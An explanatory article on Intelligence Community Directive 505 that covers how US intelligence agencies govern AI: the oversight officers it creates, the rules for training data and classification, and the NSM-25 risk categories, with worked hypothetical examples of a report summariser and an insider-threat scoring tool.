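# Intelligence Community Directive 505: the rules for artificial intelligence in US intelligence agencies

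## What the directive is, and who must carry it out

Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505) sets common rules for how US intelligence agencies acquire, build, use and oversee artificial intelligence (AI). Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It was the first directive on AI to cover all the agencies. It drew in part on NSM-25, a Biden memorandum of October 2024 that President Trump has since rescinded.

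The Intelligence Community (IC) consists of 18 organisations, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence offices of several departments. Official texts call each of them an "IC element". The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the community, with support from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Most elements also belong to a department, as the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense. The DNI therefore makes policy for agencies that also answer to a department secretary, which helps explain much of ICD 505.

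The current text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI that an element develops, acquires or uses, and AI that others develop or use on its behalf. It uses the definition of AI in federal law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that humans define. This definition is broad enough to include both chatbots and programs that pick out vehicles in satellite images.

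### What kind of rule an ICD is

The system of directives dates from April 2005, when ODNI made them the "principal means" by which the DNI gives the agencies guidance, policy and direction. ICD 101, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy System* (2009), sets the rules for making policy and ranks the types of policy document. ICDs rank highest and provide "definitive direction" to the community. Policy guidance comes next and explains how to carry them out, followed by standards, which set procedures and specifications. Only the DNI, or the principal deputy when the DNI is absent, signs an ICD.

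An ICD binds every element of the intelligence community, including those inside other departments. Each element must write internal policies that match the directive and must tell ODNI when an existing policy conflicts with it. ICD 101 does not cover companies, so a vendor's obligations would have to come from its contract with an agency.

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives and Policy Guidance* (2009) sets out two ways to change an ICD. A revision changes the substance and follows the same path as a new directive. ODNI drafts it, and the elements normally get ten business days to comment through a group of their senior policy representatives. If an element head still objects after that, the DNI or the DNI's designee must hear of the disagreement before anyone signs. A technical amendment is much quicker. The designee notifies the group and issues a memorandum. Technical amendments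 include changes that leave the substance alone, as well as any change required by a controlling law or executive order, which can be substantive. In ODNI's later guidance, *Intelligence Community Policy Memoranda*, the designee is the Assistant DNI for Policy and Strategy, the office that signed the 2025 technical amendment to ICD 505.

Only the intelligence community itself enforces the directive. ICD 101 calls for policies that are "enforceable and implementable" and for compliance checks, but its 2009 text sets no penalty for an element that fails to comply and gives no right or remedy to anyone outside the community. (ODNI amended ICD 101 again in October 2019, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index, *Intelligence Community Directives*.) ICD 505 adds no penalty, right or remedy either. It requires each element to have procedures for handling reports of AI misuse, including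 anonymous complaints when appropriate. The reports go to the element's own AI officer, to oversight offices and, as appropriate, to ODNI. People who believed that an agency's AI had wronged them would have to rely on another law, such as the Privacy Act of 1974.

### How it came about

Before the directive there was ethical advice. In 2020 the community adopted ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, together with a longer framework for staff who are deciding whether and how to buy, build or use an AI system. MeriTalk listed the six principles:

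- respect the law and act with integrity
- be transparent and accountable
- be objective and equitable
- keep development and use centred on humans
- be secure and resilient
- draw on science and technology

ODNI presented these as general norms that supplemented existing law without changing it. Congress later told the DNI to keep AI policy consistent with them, and ICD 505 makes following the community's ethics guidance a minimum safeguard for every element's AI.

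Congress first legislated on the subject on 23 December 2022, in section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, one of the yearly laws that authorise intelligence spending. The section is now codified at 50 U.S.C. 3334m, and the official edition of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title prints it as it stood before the latest changes. The original version required the DNI to establish and periodically review policies on AI, with the stated aim to "accelerate and increase" its adoption; to keep those policies in line with the 2020 principles; and to give the elements guidance on budgeting for AI. It also required each element head to choose a senior official as "designated element lead" for AI. It set no deadline for the policies and specified little of their content.

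A second act supplied both on 22 December 2023. It gave the DNI one year to establish policies that would do six things:

- create a shared vocabulary for AI
- set minimum guidelines for evaluating how models perform, for instance by specifying when to retrain or retire them
- set minimum guidelines for tracking which other systems a retrained or retired model affects
- set minimum documentation requirements for AI from outside suppliers
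- set minimum standards for documenting synthetic and other artificially filled-in training data
- guide elements that take over a model from an outside developer and modify it

The DNI must review or revise these policies every year.

A group under John Beieler, Haines's science and technology adviser and a political scientist by training, drafted the directive. According to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI’s John Beieler Assumes Chief AI Officer Role* (2024), Beieler confirmed on 4 April 2024 that he had also become ODNI's Chief AI Officer. He already led a council of AI chiefs from all 18 elements, which had met every two weeks for two months and reported directly to Haines, according to Federal News Network. The council was at work almost a year before ICD 505 formally required one.

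In May 2024, at an AI exhibition in Washington, Beieler said that the draft rules would start at a very high level because "we don't want to be dictatorial" while officials were still working much of it out. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the White House, Congress and each of the agencies were contributing. Beieler would not forecast a release date, although the 2023 act had set one. In August he told The Washington Times (2024) that the rules should hold up whoever ran the government the next year, because robust testing, robust documentation and standards for civil liberties, which he described as their core, were good practice under any president. He added that the drafting group had grown out of a gathering of the agencies' machine-learning specialists more than five years earlier.

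Both conversations took place before NSM-25 appeared in October 2024. The final text incorporated that memorandum's risk rules, which tied part of the directive to one president's policy after all.

In November ODNI disclosed interim guidance on how agencies may acquire and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance*. Haines signed ICD 505 26 days after the statutory deadline of 22 December 2024, and the directive still did not cover everything Congress had required. It defines AI but contains no wider vocabulary. It requires elements to test for unexpected shifts in performance but lets each decide how often. In wording close to the statute's, it instructs the community's Chief Data Officer to set minimum standards for synthetic training data. ODNI may have met the remaining requirements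 in documents it has not published. As written, though, much of ICD 505 leaves others to write the rules.

### What the statute now requires by itself

The third change came on 18 December 2025, eleven months after the directive, in the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Sections 6602 and 6603 replaced the "designated element lead" with a "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer", which every element must now have by law and not only under the DNI's policy. According to an unofficial consolidated copy, PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026), each element head must name a senior official to the post in coordination with the DNI, and these officers must meet regularly with the DNI.

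The position of the chief for the whole community is less secure, because the amended section gives the IC Chief AI Officer two tasks but does not create the office. One task is to set standards for testing models in proportion to risk, with benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and object recognition. The law allows the DNI to appoint "any officer" to do this instead. The other task is to set standards for secure computing environments in which elements can test a model before they acquire it, and the law names no substitute for this one.

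If a DNI withdrew ICD 505, the elements would still need their Chief AI Officers. The qualifications for the job, the deadlines for filling it and the formal council would lapse, because section 6702 doesn't include them.

The 2025 act added other duties that bear on these offices:

- The community's Chief Information Officer has until 18 December 2026 to identify the AI systems that other elements could most easily reuse.
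- Element Chief AI Officers must then adopt policies to promote sharing the code and models behind those systems, as far as the protection of sources and methods allows.
- Element heads must track and evaluate how their AI performs, whether they bought it or built it.
- The DNI must apply the community's AI policies, to the greatest extent possible, to publicly available models that run in classified environments.

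Congress also specified that the new provisions on testing and on public models do not authorise officials to direct a vendor to alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

### The IC Chief AI Officer

The DNI chooses this officer, and ICD 505 lists 24 duties for the job but no qualifications. The officer advises the DNI on AI, sets the community's strategic direction and is the "accountable official" for carrying out the directive. Much of the job is writing rules for others. The officer issues standards and guidance, including guidance on data that may contain information about US citizens and others with similar legal protection (U.S. person information). The officer also establishes a common risk management framework and designates a central registry of AI models.

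The role involves a tension because the same person must speed up the adoption of AI and make sure that it is "responsible and ethical". Congress set the first aim in 2022, and it recurs throughout the directive.

Beieler held the forerunner of this post at ODNI in 2024. Allison Curran, a chemist by training, holds the post now, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page. She chairs the council of Chief AI Officers and is also Deputy DNI for Policy and Capabilities and ODNI's Director for Science and Technology. She serves under Jay Clayton, who became DNI on 3 August 2026 and can revise the directive that Haines signed.

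### The officers in each element, and their council

Each element head had to report the name of the element's Chief AI Officer in writing within 30 days of signature, by 16 February 2025. The limit for later appointments is 15 days. The head chooses the officer "in coordination with" the IC Chief AI Officer, who keeps the list of these officers. If an element already had a Chief AI Officer under Executive Order 14110, a Biden order that President Trump later revoked, the same person could fill both roles.

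The officers should be senior, and ODNI sets four minimum qualifications:

1. authority to speak for the element on AI
2. the skills, knowledge and expertise to do the job
3. enough insight into how the element develops, uses and acquires AI to carry out the directive
4. an understanding of how to protect civil liberties and privacy and how to reduce unintended bias in the element's AI

The officer must "oversee and coordinate" the element's work on AI, including purchasing, staffing and finances, but the directive does not give the officer control of the budget. The officer also oversees each system until the element retires it, and informs the IC Chief AI Officer about progress when asked.

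The IC Chief AI Officer chairs the IC Chief AI Officer Council, which includes all the element officers. Nine officials advise the council: the community's chiefs of information, data, finance, information security and personnel, the head of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer, and two officials from ODNI's acquisition and mission integration offices. The council discusses strategy, risk and shared practice. The IC Chief AI Officer must consult it before deciding several matters, such as the risk framework and the contents of the model registry, but does not need its consent, and the directive mentions no votes.

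### The coordinating officers

Three other officials have a say in what the IC Chief AI Officer writes. (A fourth, the community's diversity chief, had a role in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* as Haines signed it, which the 2025 amendment removed.)

The IC Chief Information Officer, now Douglas Cossa, has the narrowest task. He must work with the IC Chief AI Officer to ensure that the community's shared computing environment can support AI and that new AI guidance fits existing rules on information technology.

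The IC Chief Data Officer looks after the data that goes into AI throughout a system's life and sets the documentation standards for training data. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that reached the full Senate in May 2026, would repeal the statute that establishes this post. If the bill became law, ODNI would have to reassign the data duties in ICD 505.

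ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer has the broadest responsibilities of the three. The officer works with the IC Chief AI Officer to ensure that guidance under the directive protects privacy and civil liberties, and that the elements build those protections into their own procedures. The officer also develops the guidance that elements follow when they assess an AI system's impact. At least once a year, the officer reports to the DNI on this oversight work, such as evaluations of how agencies manage risk. The directive does not require the report to be shared with Congress or the public. Rebecca Richards, previously the NSA's first director of civil liberties and privacy, now heads the ODNI office that handles these subjects.

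### Who decides

None of these ODNI officials has a general power to stop an element from using an AI system. The IC Chief AI Officer writes guidance and collects reports, but the agency that runs a system makes most of the decisions about it.

| Decision | Who makes it | The IC Chief AI Officer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI system suits a given use | The element | None in the individual case |
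| Whether to waive a minimum safeguard for a sensitive use | The element | Receives a report, normally within three days |
| Whether an AI system could reveal classified data it has processed | The element's Chief AI Officer | Writes guidelines and tries to reconcile conflicting findings |
| How AI may handle U.S. person information | The IC Chief AI Officer, within the Attorney General's guidelines | Writes guidance that elements must implement, in coordination with the data and civil liberties officers |
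| Whether to add restrictions on the use of AI across the community | The IC Chief AI Officer | Decides after consulting the council |

The power in the last row is the closest to a veto. By adding a restriction to the common risk framework, the IC Chief AI Officer could rule out a whole category of use for all 18 elements. This would be a slow way to deal with one troubling system at one agency. In such a case, the officer can ask the element for information, raise the matter in the council or take it to the DNI.

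## Taking an AI system from proposal to retirement

A hypothetical example shows how the directive's requirements fit together. Agency A licenses a commercial language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 10,000 of the agency's own intelligence reports so that it can draft summaries. One report is Top Secret, the highest of the three US classification levels, and the other 9,999 are Secret. Some of the reports mention US citizens. Analysts at Agency B, another member of the intelligence community, also log in to the system and use its summaries.

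### Step 1: scope

ICD 505 applies only to AI. Under the federal definition it adopts, an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. It also uses input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turns those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options for information or action. The summariser qualifies because it uses a language model, which predicts text.

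ODNI exempts three kinds of AI, each only if it meets every condition:

- Free public AI is exempt if it is generally available to the public without charge, the agency accesses it on the same terms as the public, no intelligence agency has modified it, and the agency's use complies with law and policy. The community's risk management framework still applies.
- AI on trial is exempt if the agency is testing a vendor, a commercial product or a free tool to decide whether to acquire it, and does not otherwise use it in operations.
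- AI from a parent department is exempt if the department makes it available, the agency does not use it for intelligence purposes, and it does not run on an intelligence community network.

| Case | Does ICD 505 apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A free public chatbot | Only the risk framework | The agency uses it unmodified, lawfully and on public terms |
| The same chatbot under a paid contract | Yes, in full | It is no longer free of charge |
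| A vendor trial | No | The exemption ends if an analyst uses the results in real work |
| A parent department's personnel tool | No | It handles matters such as leave requests and stays off intelligence networks |

The requirement of lawful use matters most when someone enters classified information into a public chatbot. In a notice of 30 March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the government's handling of classified information, prohibited staff from entering it into AI systems connected to the internet or to other infrastructure outside the agency's control (ISOO 2026). An analyst who pasted a Secret report into a free chatbot would break that rule. On a literal reading, the whole directive would also apply to that use.

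It is less clear whether ICD 505 covers a free model that an agency downloads and runs unmodified on a classified network. The agency could argue that the model is exempt, because the directive's exemption does not exclude classified networks. But a newer statute, the December 2025 act excerpted in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the DNI to apply the community's AI policies to such models "to the greatest extent possible".

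The summariser meets none of the exemptions, because Agency A pays for the model, has modified it and uses it for intelligence work. The directive names no official to decide less obvious cases and does not require a record of the decision. A trial could therefore turn into daily use without anyone noting when the exemption ended.

### Step 2: training data and information about Americans

Agency A may fine-tune the model only on synthetic data or on data it obtained and uses lawfully. The most important rules come from Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, and the guidelines the Attorney General approves for each agency under it. Intellectual property law, the Privacy Act and the intelligence community's policy on commercially available information also apply. Agency A must also follow any guidance from the IC Chief AI Officer on U.S. person information.

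Government lawyers had already written interim guidance on foundation models in 2024. The guidance, which ETO AGORA reproduces as *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), covers three stages of work with a model.

At the acquisition stage, licensing a model does not generally count as "collecting" the data the vendor trained it on, so Agency A does not collect information on every American mentioned in the training data. That could change if an agency had the ability, authority and intent to access the data in its original form.

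The rules for fine-tuning are stricter. Agency A must have an authorised purpose and determine that its use of the reports complies with its guidelines, including any applicable rules on querying, keeping and sharing the information. If a report draws on surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the agency should first coordinate with the Department of Justice and ODNI.

Prompts can also trigger these rules. If Agency A fine-tunes the model on data with search restrictions, those restrictions may apply to every prompt. When a prompt returns information that the agency does not already hold, and an analyst copies, saves or uses it, the agency should presume that it has collected that information.

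The guidance does not authorise an agency to give another agency access to a model that it has fine-tuned on collected information. Any proposal to give Agency B access to Agency A's model needs its own legal and policy review, even if Agency A trained the model lawfully.

In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) argues that rules written for databases make little sense for fine-tuned models. The Department of Defense's guidelines, for example, let an agency keep unevaluated U.S. person information for no more than five years. An agency could delete an expired report from its files, but the report would still influence the weights of a model fine-tuned on it, the numbers that determine the model's output. No reliable method removes that influence short of retraining, so the agency might have to scrap the model over one document. Sharing rules could also require every user to have permission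 to see the whole training set. Feldman expects cautious agencies to buy commercial models that they cannot inspect or adapt.

This argument assumes that the rules cover the weights as well as the reports. The guidance applies the rules to "the covered information" and only "where applicable", which allows a more lenient reading, but Feldman doubts that cautious agency lawyers would adopt it. Exempting all weights would go too far, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. Feldman acknowledges that risk and proposes lighter rules for models with proven safeguards against it, followed by changes to the Attorney General's guidelines that would distinguish storing information from learning from it. The lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman says ODNI has not published a revision.

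Agency A could avoid part of the problem by leaving the model unmodified and connecting it to a searchable store of reports. This design, known as retrieval-augmented generation, would fetch the relevant reports for each request, and the agency could delete expired reports from the store. The Attorney General's guidelines would still apply to the reports. The system can be slower than a fine-tuned model and may produce worse summaries.

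Congress has not settled how agencies may train models on classified data. The House Intelligence Committee's version of the 2025 act proposed a single policy for the whole community that would maximise the amount of data available for training. The act as passed (U.S. Congress, 2025) has four sections on AI, but none covers this subject. The practice may soon become more common. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to let companies do this in accredited data centres, while the Pentagon kept ownership of the data.

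Agency A records this step by documenting its training data, and the IC Chief Data Officer sets minimum standards for that documentation. The file should list each report with its origin, legal basis and markings. If the agency documents the 10,000 reports only as a batch, it could easily miss the Top Secret one.

The vendor's own training data is harder to document. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* urges agencies to evaluate the training data of systems they are considering and to avoid, where practicable, public models found to contain information on Americans that the vendor obtained unlawfully. These recommendations express the opinion of the two intelligence committees and are not legal duties.

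### Step 3: approval for the given use

Under ICD 505, each agency must have a process for deciding whether to accept an AI system and whether it suits the particular use. The agency chooses who approves the system, what criteria they apply and what form they use.

Approval covers only a specific use of a model. Agency A can approve the summariser for its own reports, but Agency B must make its own decision, because a model trained on one agency's reports may summarise another's badly. If analysts later wanted to use the system to rank people for surveillance, they would need a new approval and perhaps the additional safeguards for restricted uses.

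When necessary for compliance, the agency must also consult its Chief AI Officer during the separate security review that authorises a computer system to operate. The House Intelligence Committee wanted agencies to notify Congress whenever such a review of an AI system took more than 60 days, but the AI sections of the final act do not include this requirement.

Agency A will want to know whether someone could trick the model into repeating its training reports. Staff may use such malicious techniques only if the Chief AI Officer approves them in advance for an authorised activity such as testing. The statute behind the directive (unofficial copy at congress.wiki) requires guidelines on when agencies should test models for such vulnerabilities.

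The quality of the summaries needs its own test. Summarising is not among the common uses for which the 2025 act specifically requires benchmarks, so Agency A has to devise a benchmark unless the IC Chief AI Officer adds one. The agency could count how often a summary omits an important caveat or adds a claim that the report does not contain.

Agency B's use may also depend on the vendor's licence. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) shows that the community's Chief Information Officer must provide model contract terms on data rights and on reducing dependence on proprietary information. Agency heads must consider these terms but may reject them.

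The best evidence of approval would be a signed decision that records the model version, the permitted use and the test results. Without those details, an agency could replace the model or expand its use and still cite the original approval.

### Step 4: the model registry

Agencies must keep track of where their AI came from throughout its life. To support this, the IC Chief AI Officer must designate a registry as the community's central inventory of models. After consulting the council, the officer decides what each entry contains. Agencies must then document and register every model.

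The duty to register begins only when the officer designates the registry, and ICD 505 sets no deadline for doing so. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (July 2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone was serving in the post. ODNI's website now lists Allison Curran in the role. Until a registry exists, Agency A has nowhere to register the summariser but must still track its provenance.

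A useful entry would identify the commercial model, the training reports, the approved use and the agency responsible. It should describe the fine-tuned version separately, because the vendor's original model has never processed the Top Secret report. In their joint statement, the intelligence committees also recommended recording where training data came from when that information is readily available, for example in a model card, a standard summary of how a developer built and tested a model.

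Staff across the community must be able to find and read the entries, subject to law and policy. Agencies may put especially sensitive entries, which are exempt from the community's discovery rules, in separate registries. If Agency A did this, Agency B might start using the system without knowing about the Top Secret report.

### Step 5: classification

AI can absorb classified data and later disclose it. Agency A's Chief AI Officer must therefore determine whether the summariser has the "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" classified data to which an authorised person has exposed it. The finding determines how staff mark the summaries:

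- If the model has that potential, each output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of all the data to which the model has been exposed. Control markings limit who may receive information, for example by excluding foreign partners. Staff may mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance warrants it.
- If the model does not have that potential, staff mark its output like comparable material produced without AI.

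In the example, a positive finding means one report in 10,000 sets the default marking for every summary. Even a summary of an unclassified news article would be marked Top Secret and carry that report's control markings. The system would have to run on a network approved for Top Secret data, so analysts at Agency B with only a Secret clearance could not use it.

Agency A's surest response would be to remove the Top Secret report and fine-tune the original commercial model again on the other 9,999. Deleting the report from the training files would not be enough, because the existing weights would still reflect it. If an authorized official approved a Secret version of the report, the agency could include that version instead.

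The agency could also test whether the report can be extracted from the model. Feldman notes that models are most likely to memorise passages that appear often or contain unusual patterns. A report that appears only once may leave little trace, although a distinctive code name in it could be easier to recover. If the tests recovered nothing, the Chief AI Officer might conclude that the model lacks the reasonable potential to reveal the report. ICD 505 sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable" and leaves the IC Chief AI Officer to develop guidelines.

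Another option is to keep the model as it is and lower the marking of individual summaries under existing classification guidance. This could work for a few important documents but would be slow for thousands.

ICD 505 also leaves unclear what counts as exposure, because it does not distinguish data that changes a model's weights from data the model only reads in a prompt. The ISOO notice separates "open" systems, which may adapt to what users enter, from "closed" ones, which stay fixed until a developer changes them. If the summariser is closed, Agency B's prompts do not change the model, which is a good reason to ignore them when marking later summaries. If it is open, one Top Secret prompt could affect every later summary. However, the notice does not settle how to read ICD 505, and it is also unclear whether reports that a system retrieves from a separate store count as exposure.

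Even a model that passes the test can produce a summary that needs a higher classification marking than its sources, because several Secret facts can reveal something Top Secret when combined. The record for this step should include the Chief AI Officer's finding, the tests behind it and the classification guidance that staff followed. An overcautious finding would keep summaries from people who need them, while a careless one could put Top Secret information on a Secret network.

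### Step 6: use, changes and removal

Once the summariser is in use, the agency must tell recipients when AI "produced or substantially influenced" a summary, for example with a watermark. It may omit this notice for operational or security reasons or to protect intelligence sources and methods. ICD 505 does not define "substantially", so agencies could differ on whether to label a summary that an analyst has largely rewritten.

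Congress may revisit these rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposed review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. The bill would also require guidance on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence, and labels on AI output that informs lethal targeting.

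Staff must understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with, and they are accountable for the analysis and decisions they base on its output. They must also be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. If an analyst at Agency B passes on a summary that names the wrong suspect, the analyst is accountable for the error. To catch such errors, analysts need to compare the summary with the original report, and ICD 505 requires agencies to keep output traceable to its inputs as far as practicable. Tracing output is difficult with a fine-tuned model, because a false detail may come from its training instead of the report it is summarizing.

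Each agency must have procedures for reports of misuse, and must tell users how to give feedback on performance and how to report concerns about privacy, civil liberties or unintended bias. It also needs a process for deciding who is accountable for wrong or unexpected output, but ICD 505 does not explain how agencies that share a system should divide that responsibility. They would do well to agree on this in writing, because otherwise each could assume that the other is dealing with a complaint.

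Agency A must keep testing the model for unexpected changes in performance, continuously or at intervals it chooses. The intelligence committees recommended testing under real-world conditions and setting criteria in advance for retraining or retiring a system. The agency could decide to suspend the summariser if its error rate exceeded a fixed limit.

The agency must also periodically audit the system's performance and compliance, including its hardware, software and data. It conducts the audit itself, and its own staff must be able to review and verify the results. ICD 505 does not require an outside auditor, so people outside the agency might not notice a weak audit.

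An agency must notify the IC Chief AI Officer at least 30 days before an expected change that could significantly harm another agency's necessary operations or degrade a function that an agency performs for the community. If a change like this is unexpected, such as a vendor suddenly withdrawing the model, the agency must notify the officer as soon as practicable.

The notice goes to the IC Chief AI Officer, not directly to Agency B. The officer passes it to the council as appropriate and may help resolve any problems. ICD 505 only encourages Agency A to discuss the change with Agency B beforehand. Agency A also judges whether the harm would be significant enough to require notice, and it might send none if it did not know how heavily Agency B relied on the summaries. The guidelines that Congress required in 2023 on tracking affected systems could reduce that risk.

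Agency A's Chief AI Officer remains responsible for overseeing the summariser until its removal. ICD 505 does not specify whether the agency should delete the weights or archive them. If the model could still reveal the Top Secret report, any remaining copy would have to stay on a Top Secret network. A complete record would show when Agency B's access ended, what happened to each copy and who approved that. Without such a record, the agency could overlook a backup that still contains information from reports it has deleted.

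## The risk rules taken from the October 2024 memorandum

For riskier uses of AI, ICD 505 relies on rules that the Biden White House published in October 2024. An agency could, for example, use AI to help decide whom to put on a terrorist watchlist or which employee to investigate. Using it to draft summaries for analysts to check is fairly mild by comparison.

### What NSM-25 ordered

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. It applied to the intelligence agencies, and to other agencies when they used AI as part of a national security system, which is a government computer system for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons. Agency heads had to monitor and reduce nine kinds of risk from their AI, including physical harm, discrimination, staff misunderstanding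 a system's limits, and models revealing their training data.

The memorandum left the detailed rules to a companion document, the AI Framework, but required that document to provide for a Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board at each agency. The Framework also had to include guidance on prohibited and "high-impact" uses, minimum safeguards, an annual inventory and a process for waivers. ICD 505 repeats the requirement for the officer but does not mention the boards.

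ODNI had to issue guidance for all 18 elements within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, and review it every year. ICD 505, which Haines signed 85 days after the memorandum, supplied at least part of that guidance. ODNI also had to report to the president every year for at least five years on its work under the memorandum, and attach full reports from the CIA, the NSA and two other agencies.

### Three categories of restricted use

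The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) appeared on the same day as the memorandum. A committee of deputies from the main security departments could update it without a new presidential memorandum. The framework restricts three categories of use: prohibited, high-impact, and those that affect federal personnel.

Agencies may not use AI "with the intent or purpose" to:

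- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise legal rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion
- infer a person's emotional state, unless there is a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone
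- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country
- issue intelligence analysis that rests solely on AI output without adequately warning readers
- remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

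Two of these bans, those with the word "unlawfully", cover only conduct that was already illegal.

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, privacy, safety or democratic values. Agencies must check every existing and planned use against this definition. A use counts as high-impact by default if AI controls or significantly influences the outcome of any of these activities:

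- identifying or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, when this could affect matters such as the person's liberty, job or entry to the country
- determining someone's immigration status
- activities on a list in the government's civilian AI rules, such as facial recognition, if they take place in the United States, affect U.S. persons or bear on immigration
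- work with sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become usable as weapons
- running malicious software that can rewrite its own code without human oversight in risky ways, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure
- producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

Some activities can be either high-impact or prohibited, depending on how an agency uses AI. Using AI to help decide an asylum claim is high-impact, but AI may not make the final decision. An agency may issue analysis produced by AI alone if it warns readers and follows the minimum practices. A separate Department of Defense directive covers autonomous weapons.

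The personnel category has a lower threshold. The AI's output need only be a "significant" basis, not a principal one, for a decision that seriously affects a service member, a civilian federal employee or someone with a job offer. Hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, performance ratings and medical diagnoses count automatically.

### The minimum practices

By 22 April 2025, agencies had to start following twelve practices before using any high-impact AI, including systems they already had. Two of these practices can stop a project.

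In the risk and impact assessment, the agency sets out the system's purpose, the benefit it expects, and why AI suits the task better than the alternatives. It also documents how the system could fail and whether the data are good enough for the task. An agency that cannot see a vendor's training data must get an adequate description of them. The agency should not use the system if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, or if the system fails a separate test in a realistic setting.

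The remaining ten practices are to:

- get an evaluation from an independent reviewer outside the development team, as far as practicable
- find and reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, for instance by comparing accuracy across demographic groups
- guard against staff relying too heavily on the system
- train and assess its operators
- ensure human oversight and make clear who is accountable
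- give staff a protected way to report unsafe or prohibited uses
- monitor and test the system regularly
- have people review periodically whether its context, risks and benefits have changed
- reduce new risks as they emerge
- send especially risky uses to senior leaders for approval

Uses that affect personnel require four further safeguards. As appropriate, the agency consults the workforce about the system, and notifies affected individuals and obtains their consent. It also tells people when AI has informed an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, lets them appeal to a human. The law may limit the last two duties.

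### How ICD 505 brings the rules in

The policy section of the directive cites the memorandum and the AI Framework in three clauses, which differ a good deal in force.

**D.1.b** states that ICD 505 "advances the goals and direction" of both documents. It explains their purpose but imposes no duty of its own.

**D.3.e** requires elements to perform impact assessments "consistent with" both documents and with guidance from ODNI's Civil Liberties and Privacy Officer. It is unclear which AI uses need an assessment. The Framework requires one only for high-impact and personnel uses, but D.3.e refers to an element's AI without that limit. Read literally, the clause covers even a tool that sorts parking requests. An agency could argue that an assessment "consistent with" the Framework is needed only where the Framework requires one.

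**D.5.b** requires the IC Chief AI Officer to establish a risk management framework for the whole community and requires every element to use it. The framework must incorporate, "at a minimum", the restrictions and minimum practices of the two 2024 documents. The officer may add to them but may not drop any. ICD 505 therefore applies the prohibitions to the elements through this framework, but it sets no deadline for the officer to establish it.

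Under D.5.b, the community's own framework must cover all AI that the elements develop, acquire or use, whereas the AI Framework covers only AI in national security systems and leaves other federal uses to the civilian rules. D.5.b also applies to the free public tools that the rest of ICD 505 exempts. Asking a free chatbot to judge whether a traveller is a terrorist, for example, could be a high-impact use, in which case the agency would have to complete the twelve practices first. Realistic testing would be difficult because the company behind the chatbot could change the model at any time.

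The fourth rule that ODNI borrowed is about sharing information on contractors' AI. NSM-25 called for procedures by which the intelligence community and the Department of Defense would share information about risky AI that a contractor develops or uses. ODNI put the same duty into clause D.5.g in nearly the same words, without citing NSM-25.

### An example: scoring employees as possible leakers

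Suppose that in spring 2025 Agency C buys software that scores the agency's employees as possible insider threats, meaning people who might steal or leak secrets. The software combines badge records, file downloads and emails. It sends the highest scores to a security officer, who may suspend an employee's clearance.

Agency C must first check for prohibited uses, and two of the product's features may be prohibited. One rates how angry employees sound in their emails. The Framework allows inferring emotions only for a lawful and justified reason, and its only example is supporting the health of staff who consent. The agency's lawyers might argue that catching spies also qualifies, but switching the feature off would be safer. The other feature raises the score of anyone who writes to a member of Congress. If a score were based on that alone, the agency would be targeting someone solely for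 exercising a constitutional right. Agency C removes both features.

The remaining use is high-impact because the software significantly influences whom the agency classifies as an insider threat. It also affects federal personnel, because a score can be a significant basis for suspending a clearance. A tool that only counted downloads to predict when a server would fill up would probably fall into neither category. The White House encouraged but did not require agencies to apply the minimum practices to such tools.

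If 5 of 10,000 employees are real threats and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag about 100 innocent people and at most 5 guilty ones. A security officer who trusted a flag would usually be wrong, so training against overreliance is essential. Agency C should also check whether the software flags some groups more often than others, such as employees who travel abroad to see relatives. An employee who loses a clearance should normally learn that AI informed the decision and be able to ask a human to reconsider it.

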